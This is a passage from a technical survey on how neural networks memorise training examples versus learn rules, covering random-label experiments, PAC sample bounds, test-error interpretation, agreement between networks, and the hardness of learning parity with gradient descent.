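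It would not explain why the start-up period is the same for true and random labels. Gu and Tresp saw a slow initial phase only with random labels. Attri and Guth say their experiments don't identify the mechanism, and they offer the formula as a summary of their measurements, which come from one run per setting. The benefit also depends on how the network is trained. When Attri and Guth increased the batch size and step size in proportion to the training set, the benefit disappeared for the larger sets of random-pixel images, and the network failed to memorise those sets fully within 100 passes.

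Arpit and colleagues had earlier found the opposite. In their experiments, larger training sets took more passes to fit completely, and the increase was steeper when some of the images were noise. They used fully connected networks and required 100% training accuracy, so the two results may apply to different settings.

Memorised examples share a network's limited capacity. In Attri and Guth's experiments with a fixed batch size, the width needed to fit random labels on $n$ examples grew roughly as $n^{0.4}$, so doubling the number of examples required layers about 1.3 times as wide.

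Sequence models can depart further from a lookup table. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to memorise which points in a large network of paths are directly connected. The models represented the points in a way that reflected how many steps apart they were, even for pairs that never appeared together in training, although a table of connected pairs would have been enough for the task. After also training on some complete paths, they could give the path to end points whose full path they had never seen. This shows that memorised facts can be stored in relation to each other, but not that this always happens with arbitrary facts such as random labels, which lack the overall structure of these connections.

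### What random labels teach about the inputs

Random labels contain no information about the classes, but the first layer of a network trained on them still learns some of the structure in the photos. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2020) showed that this layer's weights line up with the principal components of the images, which are the directions in which the images vary most. For small patches of a photo, the main component is usually overall brightness.

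Maennel and colleagues' proof, for normally distributed inputs, relies on symmetry. Neither the starting weights nor the random labels favour any direction. Only the spread of the inputs distinguishes one direction from another, so any pattern in the trained weights, averaged over many runs, must follow that spread. They also found a close alignment between weights and inputs on real photos, with both random and true labels.

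Memorising random labels can make later training faster. In one experiment, a network was trained on 20,000 photos with random labels, its weights were scaled back to their original size, and it was then trained on 25,000 different photos. It learned faster than a network starting from scratch, whether the new labels were true or random.

A small convolutional network got the same benefit without any labels when the starting weights for its three convolutional layers were calculated from the images alone. After 100 training steps on true labels, its test accuracy was 40%, compared with 31% when starting from ordinary random weights. After 1,000 steps, it was 56% compared with 53%. So the information that carries over is about images in general, not the memorised pairs.

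The later layers can have the opposite effect. With different starting weights and a different number of random classes, training on random labels slowed learning on the next task. Many units in the later layers had become so specialised that they stopped responding when the task changed. Final test accuracy on true labels was lower in both cases, even where training had been faster.

Attri and Guth suggest that networks use no inductive bias, meaning no built-in preference for some solutions over others, when they memorise arbitrary labels. This claim seems too strong given Maennel and colleagues' results. Two networks can have similar first layers and still give different answers to a new photo, because the later layers determine the answer.

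### Simple patterns before noise

Real training sets often contain both a rule and some wrong labels. Networks are widely thought to fit the simple patterns first and the noise later, a view that comes from Arpit and colleagues.

Part of their evidence is that some real examples are consistently easy. They trained a network for one pass through the data, repeated this 100 times with different starting weights and orderings of the data, and counted how often the network got each of 1,000 examples wrong. With real data, it got many examples right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time. When noise replaced the images, the differences between examples were no larger than chance would produce. If the network had been storing real examples one by one, those examples should all have been about equally hard.

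Arpit and colleagues found more direct evidence by training networks on data in which they had randomised between 20% and 80% of the labels. Accuracy on held-out examples with correct labels peaked before the network had fitted the training set, then fell as the network fitted the random labels. As accuracy fell, the network's boundaries between classes also became more complicated. Arpit and colleagues measured this by the share of held-out images whose predicted class they could change by adjusting the pixels imperceptibly.

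They also found that dropout, at suitable strengths, could greatly reduce a network's ability to fit random labels with little loss of accuracy on real ones. This suggests that the network fits real labels differently, though it may still memorise some of them.

Later experiments with finer measurements confirm that networks learn the correct classes before they memorise wrong labels. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) followed fully connected networks on data with 20% to 80% wrong labels. After five passes through the data, the networks still gave the correct class for 83% to 96% of the mislabelled examples, and the wrong training label for at most 3%. They began to memorise the wrong labels after about 10 to 12 passes, when test accuracy was already falling. After 200 passes, they had memorised 96% to 98% of the wrong labels.

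*Reason to Rote* (2025) found the same order in language models trained on addition problems, some of which had wrong answers. For a sum such as 3012 + 2473, listed in the training data as 7143, the models first learned to give the correct answer, 5485, and only later switched to 7143. By the end they reproduced nearly all the wrong answers and still got nearly all new sums right.

However, *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence* (Liu and Lu, 2026) found that networks fitted wrong labels slightly sooner than correct ones, on both modular addition and handwritten digits, when every update used the whole training set.

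## Learning the rule and what test error says about it

Researchers judge whether a network has learned the rule by its answers on fresh examples, because the rule applies to every input and memorised labels don't help with unrelated new ones. Learning theory makes this criterion precise and also gives the number of examples a learner needs.

### Probably approximately correct

Valiant's criterion used a single number $h$ for both how often a learner must succeed and how accurate it must be. The modern version, which Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, sets out, uses two numbers. If $f$ is the rule and $D$ is the source of the inputs, the learner must, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, produce a function $h$ that satisfies

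$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[h(x) \neq f(x)] \le \varepsilon$$

The training inputs also come from $D$. The function is then "probably approximately correct".

Servedio explains why the definition allows both kinds of failure. Some inputs are so rare that a learner would have to see nearly every input to get them reliably right, so it can't guarantee an error of exactly zero. The training set may also be unrepresentative by chance, so the learner can't guarantee success every time. The definition does require the labels to follow some rule, because no learner could predict the next label if each one were decided by a separate coin toss.

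### How many examples a rule needs

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, calculate how many examples are enough when the learner chooses from a finite set $H$ of candidate rules. They assume that the true rule is in $H$ and that the learner may pick any candidate that fits all $m$ training examples. A bad candidate, with an error above $\varepsilon$, could fit them all by luck.

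A bad candidate gets one random example right with probability at most $1 - \varepsilon$. It gets all $m$ right with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. Since $H$ contains at most $|H|$ bad candidates, the chance that any of them fits is at most $|H|\,e^{-\varepsilon m}$. This is no more than $\delta$ if

$$m \ge \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

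Suppose there are $2^{20}$ candidates, or about a million, and $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.01$. Then $\ln|H|$ is 13.86 and $\ln(1/\delta)$ is 4.61, so about 1,850 examples are enough. Doubling the number of candidates adds only 69 examples. With $2^{40}$ candidates, a million times as many, about 3,230 examples are enough.

For addition modulo 113, a learner might consider every rule of the form $ax + by + c \bmod 113$, where $x$ and $y$ are the numbers being added. There are $113^3$ such rules, about 1.4 million. The bound is then about 1,880 sums, roughly half of the 3,830 in the training set.

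It takes $k$ bits to single out one of $2^k$ candidates, so short rules need few examples. At this accuracy, each extra bit requires 69 more. Parity rules need far fewer examples than this formula gives. For the $2^{169}$ parity rules on a 13 by 13 grid, it gives about 12,200 pictures, but after 176 there is already a 99% chance that only the right rule is left. This is because any two of these rules give different answers on exactly half of all pictures, so each random picture eliminates any given wrong rule with probability 1/2. Abbe and Sandon's 1,000 training pictures therefore contain more than enough information to identify the rule, although a learner still has to find it.

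An arbitrary table is the opposite case, because nothing shorter than the table describes it. There are $2^N$ possible tables with $N$ yes-or-no cells, and the formula gives more than $69N$ examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's proof of the "no free lunch" theorem shows why no learner can do much better. For any cell the learner hasn't seen, the possible tables can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only in that cell. The training examples are the same for both tables, so the learner gives the same answer for both, which is right for one and wrong for the other. Averaged over all tables, its error on unseen cells is therefore exactly 50%. A learner that has seen 90% of the cells has an average error of 5% over the whole table. Reducing that to 1% requires seeing 98% of the cells, and reducing it to zero requires seeing all of them.

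Bounds on test error that cover a whole set of functions at once are often too loose to be informative for large networks, and Nagarajan showed that in some overparametrised settings all such bounds are too loose. But one can measure the test error instead of bounding it in advance.

### Test error and the chance level

Once training is over, the network is a single function that doesn't depend on the test set, so there is no longer a large set of candidates to allow for. Hoeffding's inequality, which Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David also use, limits the chance that the test error on $n$ items differs from the true error by more than $t$ to $2e^{-2nt^2}$. With 10,000 test items, the measured error is within 1.4 percentage points of the true one with 95% probability. The bound doesn't depend on the number of weights, so the test is as reliable for a network with a billion weights as for one with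 ten.

A pure memoriser only looks up stored labels, which carry no information about an unrelated input, so its true error stays at chance. A function that follows the rule even approximately has lower error.

A measured test error will rarely be exactly at the chance level, even for a pure memoriser. If the chance level is $c$, the standard deviation of the result on $n$ items is

$$\sqrt{\frac{c(1-c)}{n}}$$

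If a network guesses at random, the standard deviation of its test error is 1.6 percentage points on 1,000 items with two equally common labels, and 0.3 points on 10,000 items with ten equally common labels. A reasonable convention is to call a result "at chance" if it is within two standard deviations of the chance level, which is between 46.8% and 53.2% in the first case and between 89.4% and 90.6% in the second.

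Three of the four networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on random CIFAR-10 labels are inside this range. The fourth, with a test error of 89.39%, is just outside it. This is weak evidence that the fourth network learned something, because even if all four were guessing, at least one of four independent results would fall outside the range about one time in six.

A test result at chance doesn't prove that the true error is exactly 50%. On 1,000 items, a network with a true error of 49% would usually be indistinguishable from one that guesses. Even on 10,000 items, its expected test error is only two standard deviations below 50%.

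The chance level also depends on how common each label is. If 80% of the test items have the same label, a function that always gives that label has an error of 20%, so an error of 20% on such a test is not evidence that a network has learned a rule.

### Reading a test error between zero and chance

Most test errors are well below chance and well above zero. If we assume that a network gives the right answer for a share $s$ of the inputs and guesses on the others, its test error is $(1 - s)c$, where $c$ is the error rate from guessing. On CIFAR-10, where $c$ is 90%, the small Inception's test error of 14.25% would correspond to $s$ = 84%.

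However, the same test error can arise in other ways. On a task with two equally common labels, a network has an error of 25% if it always gets half of the inputs right and guesses on the rest, or if it applies a crude rule that is right three times in four on every kind of input. A breakdown of the mistakes may distinguish these cases when the total can't. For the network that stores 30% of the sums modulo 113 and ignores the order of the numbers, a breakdown would show that nearly all the correct answers on fresh sums are for training sums with the two numbers swapped.

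A learning curve, which plots test error against training set size, gives more information. A pure memoriser's curve is flat at chance level. A falling curve shows that the training examples have something in common that also applies to new ones.

*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (Chatterjee and Zielinski, 2022) gives an example small enough to work out by hand. A linear model with six inputs and six weights, all initially zero, is trained on four examples by gradient descent with a squared loss. Each example has a nonzero input that no other example has. In the "real" dataset, the sixth input is also nonzero in every example and equals the label, which is 1 or −1. All four examples push the sixth weight in the same direction, so it grows four times as fast as each weight that is used by only one example. After training, the sixth weight is 0.8 and those four weights are 0.2.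 A fifth example with the label −1 then gets an output of −0.8, which is nearly right. In the "random" dataset, the sixth input is always zero. The four individual weights grow to 1, and the model fits the training examples just as well, but its output for the fifth example is 0.

The same calculation gives a learning curve. After training on $n$ such examples, the sixth weight is $n/(n+1)$. The output for a new example has the right sign and a size of 0.5 after one training example, 0.8 after four and 0.99 after 99. On the random dataset, the output for a new example is 0 for any $n$.

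The improvement is slower on real photos. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (*Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, 2021) trained standard ResNet18 networks on parts of CIFAR-10. The test errors were as high as 50% to 60% with 2,000 training photos and about 34% with 10,000. If the error were inversely proportional to the number of examples, as in the bound for a finite $H$, five times as many photos would have cut it to a fifth.

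A flat curve is harder to interpret than a falling one. Suppose an ideal learner for the parity task picks at random among the rules that fit its training pictures. With 150 pictures, it still has about half a million rules to choose from, and nearly all of them are wrong on half of all pictures, so its test error is about 50%. By 176 pictures, the error is almost certainly zero. Anyone who stopped at 150 would see a flat curve at chance level and might wrongly conclude that there was nothing to learn.

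The random-label control provides a baseline for the curve. On CIFAR-10, the small Inception's test error is 76 points lower after training on the true labels than after training on random ones. Any odd features of the test, such as unequal label frequencies, affect both results, so the gap must come from some relation between the photos and their labels. But random labels destroy every such relation, not only the rule, so a network could also beat the control by giving each new photo the label of a similar stored one, or by relying on a feature that usually goes with the label without being part of the rule.

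### Why the test loss can rise while the test error falls

The cross-entropy on the test set can rise while the test error falls, as Soudry and colleagues saw late in training on CIFAR-10. This can happen if the network assigns a lower probability to the correct class on the examples it still misclassifies.

A hypothetical network is tested on 100 items with two possible labels. Early in training, it gets 88 right, giving the correct label a probability of 0.8 each time, and 12 wrong, giving the correct label a probability of 0.3. The loss is 0.32 bits on each right answer and 1.74 bits on each wrong one, so the average is 0.49 bits. Later, the network gets 91 right, with a probability of 0.999 on the correct label, and 9 wrong, with a probability of 0.001. The loss is now almost zero on each right answer but about 10 bits on each wrong one, so the average is 0.90 bits. The test error has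 fallen from 12% to 9% while the test loss has nearly doubled.

The loss on each test item the network still gets wrong grows roughly in proportion to the weights of the last layer. If those weights keep growing and even one item stays wrong, the test loss will eventually rise. Dividing all the scores by a suitable constant would lower the loss again without changing any answers. A rising test loss is therefore a sign of overconfidence and need not mean the network is losing the rule.

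A test loss above that of uniform guessing (1 bit for two labels and 3.32 bits for ten) doesn't mean that a network picks labels less accurately than chance. A network that has memorised its training data and gives confident answers on new inputs can have a very high test loss even though its test error is exactly at chance.

### Agreement between networks

Measuring test error requires correct labels for the test items, which may be expensive or unavailable, but comparing two networks requires only fresh inputs. Two networks can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so the share of inputs on which they disagree is at most the sum of their test errors. If both have learned the rule with at most 1% error, they agree on at least 98% of fresh inputs. Attri and Guth found that networks that have memorised random labels disagree widely on new photos.

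Disagreement therefore sets a lower limit on the error. If two networks disagree on 30% of fresh inputs, their average test error is at least 15%, whatever the labels are. Disagreement doesn't set an upper limit, because two networks can share all their mistakes. Two networks that each have a test error of 34% could disagree on anything from 0% to 68% of the test photos.

Jiang and colleagues found that the actual figure is close to the test error itself. Nakkiran and Bansal had reported this in 2020 for networks trained on separate data. Jiang and colleagues showed that it nearly holds even for networks trained on the same data with different starting weights, or with the examples in a different order. These are their averages for networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photos:

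| What differed between the two networks | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training photos and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training photos only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the photos only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

They explain the match between disagreement and test error by calibration. Suppose that many networks, differing only in the random parts of training, vote on each photo. The group is calibrated if the share of votes for a label matches how often that label is correct. Across all photos where 80% of the networks vote "cat" and 20% vote "dog", two networks picked at random disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%. If the group is calibrated, 80% of these photos show cats and 20% show dogs, so a random network is wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, which is also 32%. The same is true for any other split of the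 votes, so the disagreement equals the test error overall.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, objected that the argument is circular in practice, because checking whether the group is calibrated on a new dataset requires the labels that the method was supposed to make unnecessary. They also found that calibration gets worse as the networks disagree more, which is when an estimate of the error would be most useful. Jiang and colleagues accept that labels are needed if calibration is in doubt, but think calibration may be safe to assume when the test items come from the same source as the training data. When they trained pretrained networks on one style of picture and tested them on another (photos, art, cartoons and sketches), the networks still roughly satisfied the equality in all but three combinations. The method seems good enough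 for a rough estimate on familiar data but not for a guarantee.

A low rate of disagreement between networks is evidence that they have learned the rule. A disagreement rate equal to the test error isn't itself evidence of this, since networks that guess independently among ten labels have a test error of 90% and disagree on 90% of inputs.

### Image generators trained on separate halves

The same check works for networks that produce images, where there are no labels. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. To generate a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. It has to learn which images are likely, rather than a rule for labels.

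In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) trained pairs of such networks on photos of faces, with no photo shared between the two training sets, then had both networks generate images from the same noise. With up to 100 training photos each, both networks produced near copies of their own training photos. With 1,000, the results resembled training photos but were distorted in places. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly identical faces that didn't resemble any photo in either training set. The networks trained on 100,000 photos also removed noise equally well from training and test photos, while those trained on very few did much better on the photos they had seen.

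If two networks trained on separate photos produce nearly identical faces, the faces can't depend on the particular photos each network saw. Kadkhodaie and colleagues consider this stronger evidence than a comparison of average training and test performance. They add that it doesn't show the networks are right, since both could have the same bias.

Pavlova and Wei (2025) later replicated the result in *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* and got similar results with two other training objectives. But when they added only a little noise to a clean photo, the two networks often changed it in different ways. At the lowest noise level, the average similarity between the directions of the networks' corrections was only 0.55, where 1 means identical directions. Heavy noise tests the overall structure of a face and light noise tests fine detail, so the networks had apparently learned the same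 structure but not the same detail.

Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, found that two networks can agree without having learned much. Their networks again produced similar outputs across two sets of 30,000 faces and two different architectures. However, a linear formula that uses only the average image and how pixels vary together gave almost the same output for both sets, and this output looked much like that of the networks. When they split the photos into two sets whose statistics differed in these respects, the networks agreed much less. Much of the agreement may therefore reflect simple statistics that any two large random samples of faces share.

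Image generators also need a different measure of success on held-out data. Marion and Wu (2026) write in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* that a classifier can fit its training set perfectly and still do well on new examples, but a diffusion model with the lowest possible training loss only produces copies of its training data. They trained models on parts of CIFAR-10 and measured how far the generated images, as a group, were from the training photos and from the test photos. The two distances stayed almost equal even as the models began to copy, because the training and test photos are similar as groups and a set of copies resembles both. The loss on held-out photos did reveal the change, since it began to diverge from the training loss when memorisation set in.

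### Agreement on the same mistake

Networks can also agree because they make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on about 14,000 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On a second set of questions, mostly with ten options, 349 models agreed on 42% of their joint mistakes, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

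*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) later found an even higher figure, with models that got a question wrong choosing the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. If the models' mistakes had been independent, voting should have removed many of them.

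These models weren't independent in the way that two networks trained on separate halves of a dataset are. Some shared an architecture or a developer, and their training texts probably overlapped. Some of the shared mistakes could also be errors in the answer key. Models can also choose the same wrong option for reasons unrelated to any particular training set, in which case training them on separate data wouldn't prevent the agreement. Low disagreement shows that networks compute similar functions, but checking whether that function is the rule requires at least some correct labels.

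### What the inference depends on

A low test error is evidence that a network has learned the rule only if the test items are fresh. A network that has only memorised its training examples can score well on leaked items and near copies of those examples. Items can also stop being fresh through repeated use. If someone trains 1,000 networks and reports the one with the lowest test error, the margin for 10,000 items grows from 1.4 points to 2.3, because any of the 1,000 results could have been lucky. The margin can be larger still if test results influenced the design of the networks.

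The test items must also come from the same source as the training data. Servedio compares a change of source to an animal that learned which plants are good to eat in the savannah and then finds itself in a rain forest. Suppose one kind of input makes up 1% of the source, and a network gets every input of that kind wrong and all others right. Its test error is 1%, but on a source where half the inputs are of that kind, its error is 50%. The low test error was accurate for the first source, but the network hadn't learned the rule for every possible input.

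With too few test items, we can't tell a partial rule from guessing, and a perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems. A network with a true error of 3% would still get 100 out of 100 items right about 5% of the time. With 10,000 items, the true error would have to be as low as 0.03% for the network to have the same chance of a perfect score.

A test error describes the weights at the moment of the test. With more training, the error can rise, as it does when a network starts to fit wrong labels, or it can fall long after the training error has reached zero. So a network whose test error is at chance may still learn the rule if training continues.

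## Why gradient training can store the samples when a short rule exists

On the parity task, gradient training can lead a network to memorise the examples without learning the rule, even though the rule fits in one sentence. This differs from training on random labels, where the network can only memorise because there is no rule to learn.

Abbe and Sandon trained their network on the 1,000 grid pictures from random starting weights for up to 80 passes through the data. The network learned the training set but did no better than guessing on 1,000 fresh pictures, the same result that random labels would have produced.

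### Enough data and enough units

The 1,000 pictures are far more than it takes to single out the rule, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the failure. A computer can find the rule by solving linear equations. Let $s_i$ be 1 if square $i$ counts towards the label and 0 if it doesn't. Each picture then gives one equation, because its label determines whether the sum of $s_i$ over its black squares is even or odd.

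Take a grid of three squares. Suppose that a picture with squares 1 and 2 black has the label "odd", one with squares 2 and 3 black has the label "even", and one with all three black has the label "even". Modulo 2, the equations are

$$s_1 + s_2 = 1, \qquad s_2 + s_3 = 0, \qquad s_1 + s_2 + s_3 = 0$$

Adding the first and third equations gives $s_3 = 1$. The second then gives $s_2 = 1$ and the first gives $s_1 = 0$, so the rule counts squares 2 and 3. With 169 squares, the same method takes about five million single-bit additions, which a laptop can do in well under a second.

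The network was also large enough to compute the parity, although gradient descent didn't find weights that do so. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) gives weights with which a single hidden layer of $|S| + 1$ units computes the parity of any set $S$ exactly. For the full grid, that is 170 units. Abbe and Sandon's network has only 128 units per layer, but it has three layers and can compute the parity in two stages. The number of black squares is between 0 and 169. Thirteen units in the first layer can fold this range into a zigzag that rises to 13, falls back to 0, rises again and so on, which keeps even numbers even and odd numbers odd. About 14 units in the second layer can then separate the even values from the odd ones.

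### The part of the gradient that depends on the rule

The gradient is the only guide that training has, so the question is how much it depends on which parity is the right one. Let $f_w(x)$ be the network's output on picture $x$, and let the loss be half the squared difference between output and label, averaged over all possible pictures. The slope of the loss with respect to weight $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k} = \mathbb{E}[f_w(x)\,g_k(x)] - \mathbb{E}[p_S(x)\,g_k(x)]$$

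where $g_k(x)$ is how fast the output on $x$ rises as $w_k$ goes up. The first term is the same for every parity rule. Only the second depends on $S$, and it is the correlation between the rule and $g_k$. (Correlation here means the average of the product.)

No function can have a sizeable correlation with many parities, because different parities are uncorrelated with each other. For example, the parity of squares 1 and 2 times the parity of squares 1, 2 and 3 equals $x_3$, because the first two squares appear twice and cancel. $x_3$ is +1 half the time and −1 half the time, so its average is zero. The product of any two different parities also averages zero, since at least one square belongs to only one of the two sets. It follows that the squares of a function's correlations with all the parities add up to the function's mean square.

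For example, let $g$ be 1 if at least two of three squares are white and 0 otherwise, so that its mean square is 1/2. Its correlation is 1/2 with the empty parity (which is always +1), 1/4 with each single square, 0 with each pair and −1/4 with all three. The squares of these eight correlations add up to 1/2, the mean square of $g$. On the 13 by 13 grid, the squared correlations with all $7.5 \times 10^{50}$ parities also add up to the function's mean square, so nearly all of them are close to zero.

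Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, turned this into a bound on the whole gradient. If the true rule is a random choice from a set $H$ of mutually uncorrelated rules, then

$$\text{Var}(\nabla L) \le \frac{G^2}{|H|}$$

The left side measures how much the gradient changes with the choice of rule, and $G^2$ is an upper limit on the average squared size of the gradient of the network's output. For parities on the grid, the part of the gradient that depends on the rule is typically at most $3.7 \times 10^{-26}$ times $G$ in size. Standard double-precision arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so rounding errors would be far larger than this part. The bound holds for any architecture and any weights, so a deeper or wider network doesn't help. It applies to squared loss and to cross-entropy with two labels.

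The difficulty appears in practice well before 169 bits. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on parities of random sets of bits. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as the inputs got longer, and with about 30 bits they saw no progress beyond chance in a reasonable time. There are about a billion parities on 30 bits, so the bound limits the rule-dependent part of the gradient to about $G/33{,}000$.

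### Why the training error still falls

The gradient contains almost no trace of the rule when averaged over all possible pictures, but the network trained on only 1,000. In a sample of that size, even unrelated functions have some correlation by chance, so training can still make progress.

Abbe and Sandon measure this with the cross-predictability, which is the average squared correlation between two rules drawn independently from the same source. On $m$ random examples it is

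$$\text{CP}_m = \frac{1}{m} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)\text{CP}_\infty$$

where $\text{CP}_\infty$ is the value over all possible inputs. For parities on the grid, $\text{CP}_\infty$ is $2^{-169}$, while $1/m$ is 0.001. Two different parities therefore have a typical correlation of about 3% on the training pictures, essentially all of it due to chance.

When the labels come from a parity, their chance correlations with the training pictures are the same size as those of random labels. Gradient descent lowers the training loss by following these correlations, and with enough weights it can continue until the network fits every training picture. The correlations depend on which pictures happen to be in the training set, so they don't help the network classify new ones. The network memorises the parity labels in the same way it would memorise random ones.

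Abbe and Sandon also compare a network trained on parity labels with one trained on random labels. They prove a limit on how much the distributions of the two networks' weights can differ. Since the second network can't beat guessing, the first can barely beat it either. For a large enough number of squares $n$, a network of polynomial size that takes fewer than $2^{n/10}$ steps can't even reach an accuracy of $1/2 + 2^{-n/10}$. At $n = 1{,}000$, $2^{n/10}$ is about $10^{30}$. The theorem requires some random noise in each update, but an exponentially small amount is enough. The linear-equation method would still work with the same amount of noise in the labels.

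However, the theorem is about gradients averaged over all possible inputs, whereas the experiment used stochastic gradient descent on a fixed set of 1,000 pictures. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) proves a related result for any type of network that can express every parity, but it also doesn't cover stochastic updates. Abbe and Sandon conjecture that ordinary random starting weights are enough to cause the failure, even without added noise.

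### When the rule is always the same

The argument so far has a gap, because the variance bound assumes a randomly chosen rule, but in the picture task every square always counts. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the full parity isn't hard for someone who knows it in advance, since a suitable recurrent network can learn it.

Abbe and Sandon (2018) appealed to symmetry in *Provable limitations of deep learning*, an earlier version of the work. Random starting weights don't favour any square, so learning the parity of one particular half of the grid is as hard as learning the parity of a random half. They expected the parity of the whole grid to behave the same way. That is plausible, but symmetry alone doesn't prove it, because there are about $5 \times 10^{49}$ ways to choose 84 of the 169 squares and only one way to choose them all.

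Shoshani and Shamir closed this gap for networks with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit is active when a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold, and the gradient for its weights depends on how well this on-off pattern correlates with the parity. For the parity of 169 squares, the correlation is about 3% if all the weights are equal, but typically below $1.7 \times 10^{-9}$ if they are random. The gradient therefore gives a unit with random starting weights practically no push towards counting the squares, although it would give a unit with equal weights a noticeable one. Shoshani and Shamir prove that gradient descent with some added noise is then little more than a random walk, and that useful progress takes a number of steps exponential in $|S|$.

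The theorem better explains why the difficulty grows with the number of bits than why training fails at 169 bits. The proof uses a simplified loss, and its constants are loose. With starting weights of standard deviation 1 and enough hidden units to compute the parity, the theorem applies only above a thousand bits.

### Where gradient descent can learn a parity

Abbe and Sandon also proved that stochastic gradient descent can learn any parity almost perfectly in a polynomial number of steps, given specially built starting weights and updates on one example at a time. In their construction, parts of the network serve as memory and other parts as circuits, and the updates carry out the steps of a different learning algorithm. The starting weights don't depend on which parity is correct. Updating on one example at a time matters because each update then contains the details of that example,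 which averaging over many examples would blur.

They see no obvious practical reason to train a network this way, but the result shows that gradient training can learn parity in some setups. The obstacle to learning it is the usual combination of random starting weights and averaged gradients.

Gradient descent can also learn parities of a few bits. If the parity depends on only three of the 169 squares, there are 790,244 candidate rules instead of $7.5 \times 10^{50}$, and the gradient can contain usable information about the right one. Learning is still slow. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) cites a conjecture that ordinary fully connected networks need at least on the order of $d^{k-1}$ steps on fresh examples to learn a parity of $k \ge 2$ out of $d$ bits. For $d = 169$, ignoring constants, the conjectured minimum is 169 steps for two bits, about 29,000 for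 three and 4.8 million for four.

Most tasks with natural images are probably more like the few-bit case. Abbe and Sandon point out that the objects in a photo are related to whether it was taken outdoors, which is related to whether the top left pixel is sky blue. A network with random weights is likely to have some unit that correlates with the colour of that pixel, so gradient descent can start from that correlation. In a full parity, by contrast, knowing 168 of the 169 squares gives no information about the label.

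### Learning the rule before memorising the examples

If a parity is small enough to learn, the outcome can depend on whether the network learns it before memorising the training set. Wang, Finn and Liu (2026), in *The two clocks and the innovation window*, measured how long image generators took to do each. Their images had 36 black or white squares, divided into groups of equal size, and every group had to contain an even number of black squares. Since they knew all the valid images, they could check whether each generated image followed the rule and whether it was a copy from the training set.

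They counted the rule as learned once more than 90% of the generated images were valid, and memorisation as under way once more than 10% were exact copies. Their diffusion models took about $10^3$ steps to learn the rule with groups of two, $10^4$ with groups of three and $10^5$ with groups of four, and the size of the training set made little difference to these times. The time to memorisation hardly depended on the rule but grew with the number of training images $N$, as roughly $35\,N^{1.14}$ steps.

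More data therefore gives the model more time to find the rule before it starts copying. The results for groups of six fit this account (the memorisation times here come from the formula, and training stopped at a million steps):

| Training images | Steps until memorisation | Six-bit rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 95,000 | not learned |
| 2,048 | 208,000 | not learned |
| 4,096 | 459,000 | learned |
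| 8,192 | 1.0 million | learned |
| 16,384 | 2.2 million | learned |

The tenfold increase per bit can't have continued to six bits, since learning the rule would then have taken ten million steps. Learning at this size was also unreliable. With groups of nine or more, no model learned the rule within a million steps, and any valid images at the end of training came from memorisation.

Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-style models, which generate an image one square at a time. These models learned the rule sooner but also memorised much sooner, after about $2.1\,N^{0.97}$ steps for $N$ images, or 6,700 steps for 4,096 images. Larger models did both faster, so extra size didn't necessarily leave more time between learning the rule and memorising.

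A model could produce valid new images without having learned parity in general. A group of six squares has only 32 valid patterns, and the training set contains all of them many times over. A model that stored these patterns and combined them freely could produce about a billion valid images, nearly all of them new. Wang and colleagues found that, for groups of up to 12 squares, most of the valid groups in the generated images had already appeared in training. This doesn't show whether the model computes parity or has stored the patterns, because the 4,096 training images already contained nearly every valid pattern of those sizes.

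The diffusion models learned to generate images with exactly $K$ white squares out of 36 about as quickly as they learned parity in groups of two, even though the count rule involves every square. The number of squares in a rule therefore isn't what makes it hard. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference in difficulty to the form of the rule, since a count is a sum and a parity is a product.

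### Labels for the intermediate steps

More data lets a network train for longer, but it doesn't make the gradient more informative. For the parity of 169 squares, even the gradient averaged over every possible picture is useless. Supplying labels for the intermediate steps does change the gradient.

Suppose the training data include the running parity after each square that counts. To predict the next running parity, the network has to multiply the previous one by the value of one more square, and there are at most 169 squares to choose from. The variance bound then allows the rule-dependent part of the gradient to be as large as $G/13$, instead of $3.7 \times 10^{-26}\,G$.

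Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had already compared the two kinds of training in 2017. Each input was a set of small pictures of sloping lines, and the label was the parity of the number of downward-sloping lines. One network trained on this label alone for 20,000 steps. A second network also had a label for the slope of each line and trained for only 2,500 steps. The second network did better, and its lead grew quickly with the number of pictures. With enough pictures, the first network made no progress.

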